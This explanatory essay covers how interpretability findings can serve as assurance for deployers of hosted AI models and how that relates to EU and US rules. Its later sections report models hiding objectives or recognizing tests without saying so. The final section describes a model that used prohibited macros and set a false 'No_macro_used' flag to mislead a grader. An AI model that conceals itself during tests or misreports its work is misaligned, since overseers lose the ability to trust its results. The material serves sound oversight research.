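# Delivering interpretability findings to AI deployers as assurance

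## What interpretability produces, and what a deployer can see

Interpretability research studies what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Most of its methods need access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or to the intermediate numbers it computes while running. Many businesses have neither, because they build products on a model that another company trained and hosts, and they receive only text from it. They are still accountable to customers, courts and supervisors for that text, so it matters whether findings from inside the model can reach them in a form they can rely on.

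The provider trains or hosts the model and holds its weights. The deployer uses the model in its own product or decisions, usually through an interface that returns only outputs. An independent verifier, such as an auditor or a testing laboratory, examines the provider's claims. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes the usual argument for a verifier, that a provider reviewing its own model has a conflict of interest. It also points out that when harm occurs, it is often unclear how responsibility is divided between the provider and the businesses downstream.

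### One request through a hosted model

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to sort its incoming email. A customer writes, "I was charged twice in March. Please refund the second payment." The insurer's software adds an instruction to label the message as a complaint, a query or a claim, and sends both to the provider.

On the provider's servers, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then revise these vectors one after another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as

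h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the running total after the attention step, and the formula omits some rescaling. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "refund" can carry information about "charged twice". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors h are activations, which are numbers the model computes internally while processing a particular input. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The server picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

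Very little of this reaches the deployer. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for developers who call its models, describes a reply containing text or a refusal, a status, and annotations such as file citations. A caller can ask for eight kinds of additional data, none of which includes activations. Six concern tools, files and images. Another is the log-probability of each output token. The last is an encrypted copy of the reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer. This copy lets a later request continue the conversation without revealing the reasoning to the caller. The sample reply for GPT-6.2 Astra also has fields for a summary of the reasoning and a count of usage.

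The insurer therefore sees the word "complaint" and, if it asked for it, a log-probability of perhaps −0.105 (a probability of 0.90), while the provider keeps the vectors that produced them.

### Five kinds of finding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes older research into why a model made a particular decision from newer research into how a model solves a whole class of problems.

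Input attribution, which comes from the older line, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version deletes one piece at a time. If "complaint" has a probability of 0.90 for the full email, 0.55 when the insurer removes "twice", and 0.89 when it removes only "Please", then the two words score 0.35 and 0.01. Well-known methods such as LIME and SHAP extend this by varying many pieces in combination. Other methods compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input number moves slightly, which requires running the calculation backwards through the weights. Barez and colleagues note that the scores from either kind of method show which parts of the input mattered but not how the model processed them.

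A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for personal data, an engineer collects texts with and without personal data, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The common linear form is

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a learned list of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Real activations have far more than three entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = −0.5. An email with the activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) gives w·h = 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. A second email, with h = (0.2, 1.0, 0.9), gives w·h = −1.0, then −1.5, and a score of about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5 the probe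 flags the first email and passes the second, and somebody has to choose that threshold. A high score means that the property is readable from the activation. It does not mean that the model used the property in forming its answer: the activation may hold information that no later layer draws on.

Whoever builds a probe has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works in the opposite direction, starting from the activations and leaving the naming until afterwards. The need for it comes from the way models store information: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one tells an observer little. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a short list of active units drawn from a much larger dictionary. It has two halves:

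- encoder: z = f(W_in·h + b_in), where f sets most entries of z to zero
- decoder: ĥ = W_out·z, an attempt to rebuild h from those few entries

Training penalises both the squared distance between h and ĥ and the total size of the entries in z. The standard version minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where a larger λ leaves fewer active units but makes the reconstruction worse. For example, suppose an activation is h = (1.2, 1.6) and the third of four dictionary units has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder returns z = (0, 0, 2, 0), the decoder computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and recovers h exactly from one active unit.

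At this point unit three is only a direction. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which it is most active and labels it with what they have in common, which might be disputes about payments. A feature is one such unit together with its label (in statistics, the same word means a column of input data). The label is a hypothesis about what activates the unit. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must also have a causal effect on behaviour related to the concept. An observer can find out whether it does only by changing the activation and watching the output.

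A circuit shows how one step of a model's computation leads to the next, which features alone do not. It is a part of the computation drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and arrows marking the flow of information between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for single prompts, the attribution graph. Each arrow carries the activation of its source feature multiplied by a connection weight, so a source at 2.0 with a weight of 0.4 adds 0.8 to its target. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the first letter of its word, then to a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole.

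Such a graph describes the model indirectly. Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, then trace the computation through the substitute, which may reach the same output as the model by a different mechanism. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Even after they prune the weaker parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

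The fifth kind of finding is ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Developers train the two together so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text produced from the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit before the model has written any of the second line, which it then ends with "rabbit". A compliance officer could read that description without training, unlike a graph with ten thousand arrows.

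The insurer might also ask the model why it chose "complaint". The reply would look much like an NLA's description, but it is another output generated token by token, like the label, and is not based on a reading of the model's activations. The same caution applies to a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Who can compute what

A deployer that sees only outputs can use just one of the five methods, input attribution, and only the version that alters the input. Gradient-based attribution needs the weights, or a provider willing to run the calculation. Probes and SAEs need activations, both for fitting and for every text they are applied to. An attribution graph needs the weights because its connection strengths come from them, and an NLA needs them because both of its halves start as copies of the model under study. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a public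 library for drawing attribution graphs, but the library works on models with open weights. The insurer could use it on a model it downloads, but not on the hosted one it pays for.

Auditors have a vocabulary for these differences. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five forms of access:

| Access | What the holder gets | Which findings it permits |
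|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and reads outputs | Input attribution by altering the input |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities, input embeddings or activations | Depends on the values; activations from one layer are enough to score texts with an existing probe |
| De facto white-box | Runs any analysis on the provider's servers but cannot copy the weights | All five |
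| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain | All five |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data, results of internal tests | None directly; the holder reads what the provider found |

Outside-the-box access is a separate dimension from black-box and grey-box access, so a deployer can have extensive documentation and still see only a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box access, so a customer who requests log-probabilities has slightly more than black-box access but still cannot see activations.

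Researchers disagree about what level of model access SAEs require. Casper and colleagues hold that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, requires at least de facto white-box access. Tlaie and Farrell list SAEs under grey-box access, arguing that information about a single layer already allows a good deal of inspection. Each placement suits a different task. Running a finished SAE takes only one layer's activations, whereas checking that a feature has the effect its label suggests means changing activations while the model runs. The lighter requirement matters more to a deployer, because a provider could return a probe score or a feature reading with each answer without exposing the weights.

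Researchers disagree about how much the deeper levels add. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and stresses that its results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because the auditor observes that behaviour directly. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee how the system will behave on untested inputs. They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can look for pandering in collected conversations using outputs alone, but access to activations makes it possible to check whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the difference, although a classifier can also fail because it is too simple to find information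 that is there. Output tests still matter to the insurer because they are the only tests it can run by itself, on the exact service it buys, including any filters the provider has placed around the model.

### From explanation to evidence

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Casper and colleagues cite a similar standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an accurate explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. Almost any reader would accept that the model labelled the email a complaint because of the words "charged twice". If the model in fact responded to the customer's surname, that explanation is unfaithful, and the insurer may have a discrimination problem that the explanation hides. Barez and colleagues complain that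 researchers often show how understandable their explanations are and give less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations. Most tests for faithfulness involve changing the model's internals and comparing the effect with what the explanation predicts.

Assurance is evidence for a stated claim about a system. It must be strong enough for someone who did not produce it to rely on, and others must be able to check it independently. Sharkey and colleagues list greater assurance over the behaviour of AI systems among the potential benefits of interpretability, but a faithful explanation can fall well short of it. For example, an accurate attribution graph for one email supports no claim about next month's emails. Similarly, a probe score of 0.73 has no clear meaning until someone states what the probe detects, at what threshold, and how often it errs.

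Much of what interpretability produces was made for engineers with access to the model, not for deployers. Suppose the model keeps mislabelling the insurer's emails, and an engineer at the provider sees that a feature labelled "legal threat" is active on harmless messages. She can suppress the feature and rerun the email, look through the training data, or drop the idea and try another. The explanation has to be right often enough to save her time, and a wrong one wastes an afternoon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes researchers working in a similar way. They read the generated descriptions for recurring themes rather than single statements, and try to confirm what they read by independent methods before fully trusting it.

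The insurer that receives the same description in a report cannot check it by a second method. It cannot rerun the email with the feature suppressed, and it cannot tell whether the example is typical or was chosen as the best of many. If the insurer repeats the explanation to a customer or a supervisor and the explanation is wrong, the insurer is accountable for the error.

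## Stating the claim that needs assurance

A business that is responsible for a model's output has to decide what it wants to claim before it asks for evidence. Suppose an insurer uses a model to classify emails. No test result would contradict the claim "Our email classifier is explainable." But the insurer can test the claim "The word 'twice' raised the probability of the label 'complaint' on this email by at least 0.3" by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

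A usable claim names the model version, the inputs it covers, the property in question and the result that would refute it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes the template "The model reliably Φ in context C", where Φ is a behaviour that a checker can confirm or reject on test cases the checker controls. Providers often supply their most impressive finding instead of the one the deployer needs, and writing the claim first guards against this. For example, an insurer that needs to know how often its model misses a complaint cannot learn that from a hundred well-labelled features.

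### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about what caused a single output. For example, the insurer might tell a customer that the model labeled an email as a complaint because of the double charge.

Claims about a detector's errors are statistical. Suppose a probe flags emails that contain health data. Its recall is the share of emails with health data that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of emails without health data that it flags. Both figures depend on the set of emails and the threshold, so a claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the emails and the threshold. People can check such a claim by labelling a sample of emails, without knowing how the detector works.

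A deployer may also need to know whether the model has a given capability or bias. One good translation of a Polish policy document shows that the model can translate Polish, though not that it does so reliably. A few thousand paired tests can measure a bias. Showing that a capability is missing is harder, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have performed below its ability.

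An absence claim is a claim that the model lacks some hidden property, such as a concealed objective. It covers every input, including those nobody has tried, and the property is one the model might hide from a tester.

### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu (Lexsi Labs, May 2026) argue that behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs, are enough to set bounds on bias and robustness and to show that a capability is present, but not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides these properties during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had them.

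How much an insurer learns from a passed test depends on how often a model with a hidden objective can conceal it. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5%, and a model without one always passes. If a model with one also always passes, the chance stays at 5% however many tests the insurer runs. If it conceals the objective only 60% of the time, one pass lowers the chance to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95), or about 3%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.03%. The tests are not independent, however, if the model can recognize all of them by the same cue. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished test settings from real use, which makes concealment a realistic worry but does not show how often it would succeed.

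They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A provider's claim that its testers found no hidden objective is fragile on both counts for the insurer, which cannot repeat the tests. Even if it could, the model's outputs would not settle whether it has a hidden objective. The definition also applies to much interpretability evidence. For example, a provider's report of a probe score is fragile as long as nobody outside the company can rerun the probe.

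Seth and Sankarapu also argue that governments already demand claims that outsiders cannot check. They coded 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, comparing the access each one presumes with the access independent testers normally get, and found none where the testers' access was enough to check every claim. This part of the paper is weaker. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text. In their worked example on California's SB 53, the explicit requirements they record are a transparency report and incident reporting. They include the absence of dangerous hidden properties because they think such a report must assume it.

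Seth and Sankarapu also answer five objections. One, from defenders of behavioural testing, is that good tests combined with a structured safety case give regulators probabilities they can act on, as in aviation and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree for bounded claims. For absence claims, they reply that aircraft and medical devices fail in better-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry, and that frontier AI has no such limits yet.

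Others would say that the real obstacle is access. The reply is that the voluntary access testers get today yields mostly behavioural evidence, and that a model's internals are hard to read even with the weights. Supporters of AI control, which means designing a deployment to limit harm even if the model is misaligned, would ask why anyone needs to know about hidden objectives. The reply is that control limits the risk only while the deployment measures keep working, whereas internal evidence concerns the model itself. A deployer may still find control more useful, since it runs its own deployment and cannot see into the model.

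The remaining objections are to interpretability itself, which critics call too immature, pointing to studies in which SAEs did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. Seth and Sankarapu respond that their proposal is voluntary and that interpretability has had some narrow successes. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, and a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Both results are limited evidence, because the probes' figures hold for the scenarios on which researchers tested them, and the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools.

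According to the paper, the strongest objection is that internal evidence could become a new form of fragile assurance. A probe can give the same result every time without detecting anything the model relies on. In response, the paper proposes a verification protocol in which three lines of internal evidence must agree, and it concedes that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if such evidence proves impossible to reproduce. Agreement would add little if all three lines rested on the same mistaken definition of the property. The paper makes a good case that outputs cannot establish that a property is absent, but its case that internal evidence can is much less complete.

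### What the EU AI Act asks for

Several of the main EU and US rules on a lender's use of AI require explanations or reasons, but none requires evidence from a model's weights or activations.

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists credit scoring among them. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Under Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu note that the Act neither defines how faithful an interpretation must be nor specifies a way to verify it. On a permissive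 reading, a heat map of the input would satisfy this requirement.

Article 53(1)(b) covers general-purpose models, which hosted language models usually are. It requires providers to give businesses that build on these models enough information to understand their capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. A provider could supply all of this without doing interpretability work such as training a probe.

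The Act treats a model and the system built on it separately, so a lender that builds and deploys its own loan software around a hosted model may legally count as the provider of that software. The lender would then have to supply the Article 13 instructions itself, while the company that holds the model's weights would have to give it only the Annex XII documentation. Software that merely summarises loan files may not be high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, unless they profile people.

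Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender might answer that a model summarised the applicant's file, and that an underwriter read the summary and refused the loan because of existing debts. This answer describes the procedure, not the model's internals, but it would mislead the applicant if the summary had misstated the debts.

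The EU has since delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, 2026). The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 13 and 14.

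Article 53 has applied since August 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, would still take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a rejected applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the delay does not cover it directly, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the delayed sections.

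### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is more exacting about reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

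This requires only limited faithfulness. The lender must name the true factors but does not have to trace the computation that connects them to the refusal. A lender using a traditional scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, can read off the largest deductions. A language model has no such list, and the lender cannot use the model's own account of its reasons instead. The lender also may not replace a strange but true reason with a more sensible one. The CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, quotes the commentary's rule that creditors must disclose the actual reasons even if applicants cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

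The status of the CFPB's guidance on AI is less settled than that of the regulation. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist unless those are the accurate and specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's online library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn, but not the 2023 one.

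Some lawyers objected to the later circular from the start. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, argued that it conflicted with existing law and created uncertainty. Even if they are right, the accuracy requirement does not depend on either circular, because it comes from the commentary.

### Models that banks buy from vendors

For banks, the audience also includes their supervisors. From 2011 the main US reference was SR 11-7, a letter on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that a bank misuses it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and one other agency.

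SR 26-2 applies the principles of model risk management even to products whose vendors keep their code, data or methods secret. Good practice is to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, to have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and to keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. According to the guidance, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical where a reviewer cannot easily assess a model's theoretical construction. The agencies offer these measures as an option and do not define them.

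The guidance has two limits that matter more to a bank using a hosted language model. The agencies exclude generative AI, calling it novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. They also state that failing to follow the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although a violation of law or an unsafe practice still can. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version for national banks, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

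PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners were already asking banks about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group followed with its own set of questions, documents and risk tiers.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers generative AI and the use of AI in credit decisions. One of its six pillars is assurance, defined as evidence that a bank's controls over the system continue to work. Assurance includes testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit, so a bank could satisfy this pillar without any findings about the model's internals.

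Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one factor a bank may use to classify risk. The law firm also stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and leaves their legal duties unchanged, even where an opaque system makes an outcome harder to explain.

Banks test AI models from the outside. Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM*, a consultancy brief that promotes Anthropic's interpretability research, describes banks that run standard data sets through a model, approximate its workings statistically and restrict its outputs to an acceptable range. These methods may give incomplete assurance, as Deloitte warns, and how incomplete it is depends on the claim being made about the model.

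### A lender writes its claims

Suppose a lender uses a hosted model to summarise loan files, and an underwriter reads each summary before deciding. The lender writes one claim of each kind.

| Kind | The lender's claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The summary of file 4417 called the applicant's income irregular because the bank statements lacked three salary payments | The phrase still appears after the lender adds the payments |
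| Detector errors | On files from January to March, the provider's probe for unsupported figures, at a threshold of 0.8, catches at least 90% of faulty summaries and flags at most 2% of sound ones | A labelled sample shows lower recall or more false positives |
| Bias | Replacing the applicant's name with one common in another ethnic group changes the share of summaries that mention a risk by at most one percentage point | Paired files show a larger change |
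| Absence | The model has no hidden objective of favouring loans that benefit the provider | Any sign of such an objective |

The lender can test the claim about file 4417 itself. Because the model may word its summary differently each time, the lender runs each version of the file 50 times. Suppose 46 summaries of the original file call the income irregular, but only 3 do after the lender adds the missing payments, and 45 do when it changes only the applicant's name. These results would support the claim well, although they wouldn't show the steps inside the model. A notice refusing credit needs to state the factors behind the refusal, but it doesn't need to explain those steps. If the underwriter relied on irregular income, the lender would now know that the phrase came from the bank statements.

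The lender needs the provider's cooperation for the detector, because a probe reads the model's activations. The provider returns a score with each summary. The lender's staff then compare a random sample of summaries with the original files, mark those that contain unsupported figures, and count the probe's errors. The provider's test results would not be enough to establish the claim, since its test texts may be very different from loan files. Stating the 2% limit in advance also shows the lender that it is agreeing to up to 200 needless reviews a month if it has 10,000 sound summaries.

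The lender can test the bias claim using only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. Suppose it runs 2,000 pairs of files. In 40 pairs only the version with the original name mentions a risk, and in 30 only the version with the new name does. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3. The interval extends past one point, so the lender has not established its claim. With 8,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.1 and 0.9, and the claim holds, although a small difference probably exists. Findings from inside the model could still help the lender decide what to test next. If a probe suggested that the model infers ethnicity from addresses, changing names alone would miss any bias that comes from addresses.

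No number of summaries can establish the absence claim. The lender could ask the provider for internal evidence, such as the results of probes built on models that researchers had trained to have a similar objective. If the probes detected nothing, that would be evidence mainly against hidden objectives similar to those the researchers had thought of.

The lender would do better to drop this claim. It could instead write that, across 8,000 pairs of files that differ only in whether the loan benefits the provider, the share of favourable summaries differs by at most one percentage point. It can test this the same way as the claim about names. To limit the harm from anything the test misses, it can have underwriters check the original documents before approving any loan that benefits the provider.

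## Reading the provider's published findings

The simplest way for a provider to deliver findings to deployers is to study its own model and publish the results. Providers publish them in research papers, system cards and risk reports. System cards describe the tests a provider ran on a model before releasing it, and risk reports make the company's case for how likely its models are to cause serious harm. Anyone can read these documents for free, but the provider decides what to study, which examples to print and what to withhold.

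Some findings from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, concern whether a model behaves well in a test because it has recognized the test. This question matters to any business that relies on test results, so the work is a useful case.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them the verbalizer, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation.

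The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces that token's vector with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then generates a description in the usual way. The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned formula converts its internal state at the last token into ĥ, a guess at the original activation h.

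Plain copies of the model do badly at this, because a verbalizer that has never been given an activation in place of a word produces nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each text by listing what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

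The main training drops the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer generates one or more descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and the software measures the squared error:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8). One description leads the reconstructor to output (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Another leads it to output (1.0, 0.0), an error of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. The first description gets the higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to produce text like it. At the same time, training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error. A further penalty makes the verbalizer less likely to drift into unreadable text.

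Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the NLA with a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of guessing the mean)

If those averages are 0.12 and 0.40, the FVE is 0.70. The supervised round typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

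### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. In one test, the researchers ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records. The description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention. A wrong title like this can still reduce the reconstruction error because it identifies the text's subject as the Joseon dynasty.

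The researchers deleted statements one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the reconstruction. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false statement that was related to the text also harmed it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both differences were too noisy for anyone to use the reconstructor to pick out the false statements in a single description.

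The two halves could also develop a private code, since they train together. Something like this happened in early experiments without the supervised round, when some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the finished NLAs for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the ordinary meaning of the words.

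It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer is adding plausible details that the activation does not contain, which it can do because it is a full language model. For example, an activation from the insurer's email might hold information about a refund and a repeated charge, and the verbalizer might add that the model suspects fraud. Probes and SAEs are much simpler, so they have less capacity to add such details. The supervised round may make this problem worse, because it trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

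NLAs invent details. In one example from Anthropic, a description of the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model check the descriptions against the source texts. In that check, statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstruction score (FVE) rose.

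All of these checks cover statements about the input, which a reader can compare with the input itself. There is no similar record for checking statements that the model suspects or plans something, which are the ones a deployer would most want to rely on.

Other kinds of evidence have supported some of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. For the couplet, they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

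NLAs can point to real causes of a model's behaviour, but the researchers needed the training data and the model itself to confirm those causes.

### Signs that a model has recognized a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 also represented this suspicion internally without writing it, a phenomenon they call unverbalized evaluation awareness.

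The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They marked a transcript if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

| Transcripts | Share marked as test-aware |
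|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Anthropic's own coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Conversations on claude.ai whose users had allowed training on them | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The two marked coding sessions were conversations about designing tests, so the grader had some reason to mark them. The rate was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never stated any suspicion.

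Nobody can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is in a test, so the researchers altered the conditions and checked whether the measure changed. They had a model rewrite test prompts to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. In all eleven evaluations the rate fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the noise. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly, as expected.

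This is fairly good evidence that the measure responds to something real, and it supports comparisons between sets of transcripts. The percentages mean much less, because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If each token independently had a 0.35% chance of producing a marked description, then 1 − 0.9965^50, or about 16%, of transcripts would be marked. With 200 tokens per transcript, about 50% would be. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure marked.

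Sampling was necessary because NLAs take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so 50 of them take 25,000 tokens, and describing every token of a 100-token email would take 50,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, since even that length would require generating five million. Training also takes a lot of compute. The main training for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A deployer is therefore much more likely to read about a sample of the provider's transcripts than to receive descriptions of its own transcripts.

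### Findings in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has included interpretability findings in several system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of these methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of test awareness and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. This is more useful than a list of labels because it addresses whether the awareness affects what the model does.

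NLAs contributed to the same audit. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro even though the instructions prohibited macros, and it added a variable to its script called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. A reader can check much of this account without trusting the NLA, because the macro and the false variable are both in the script.

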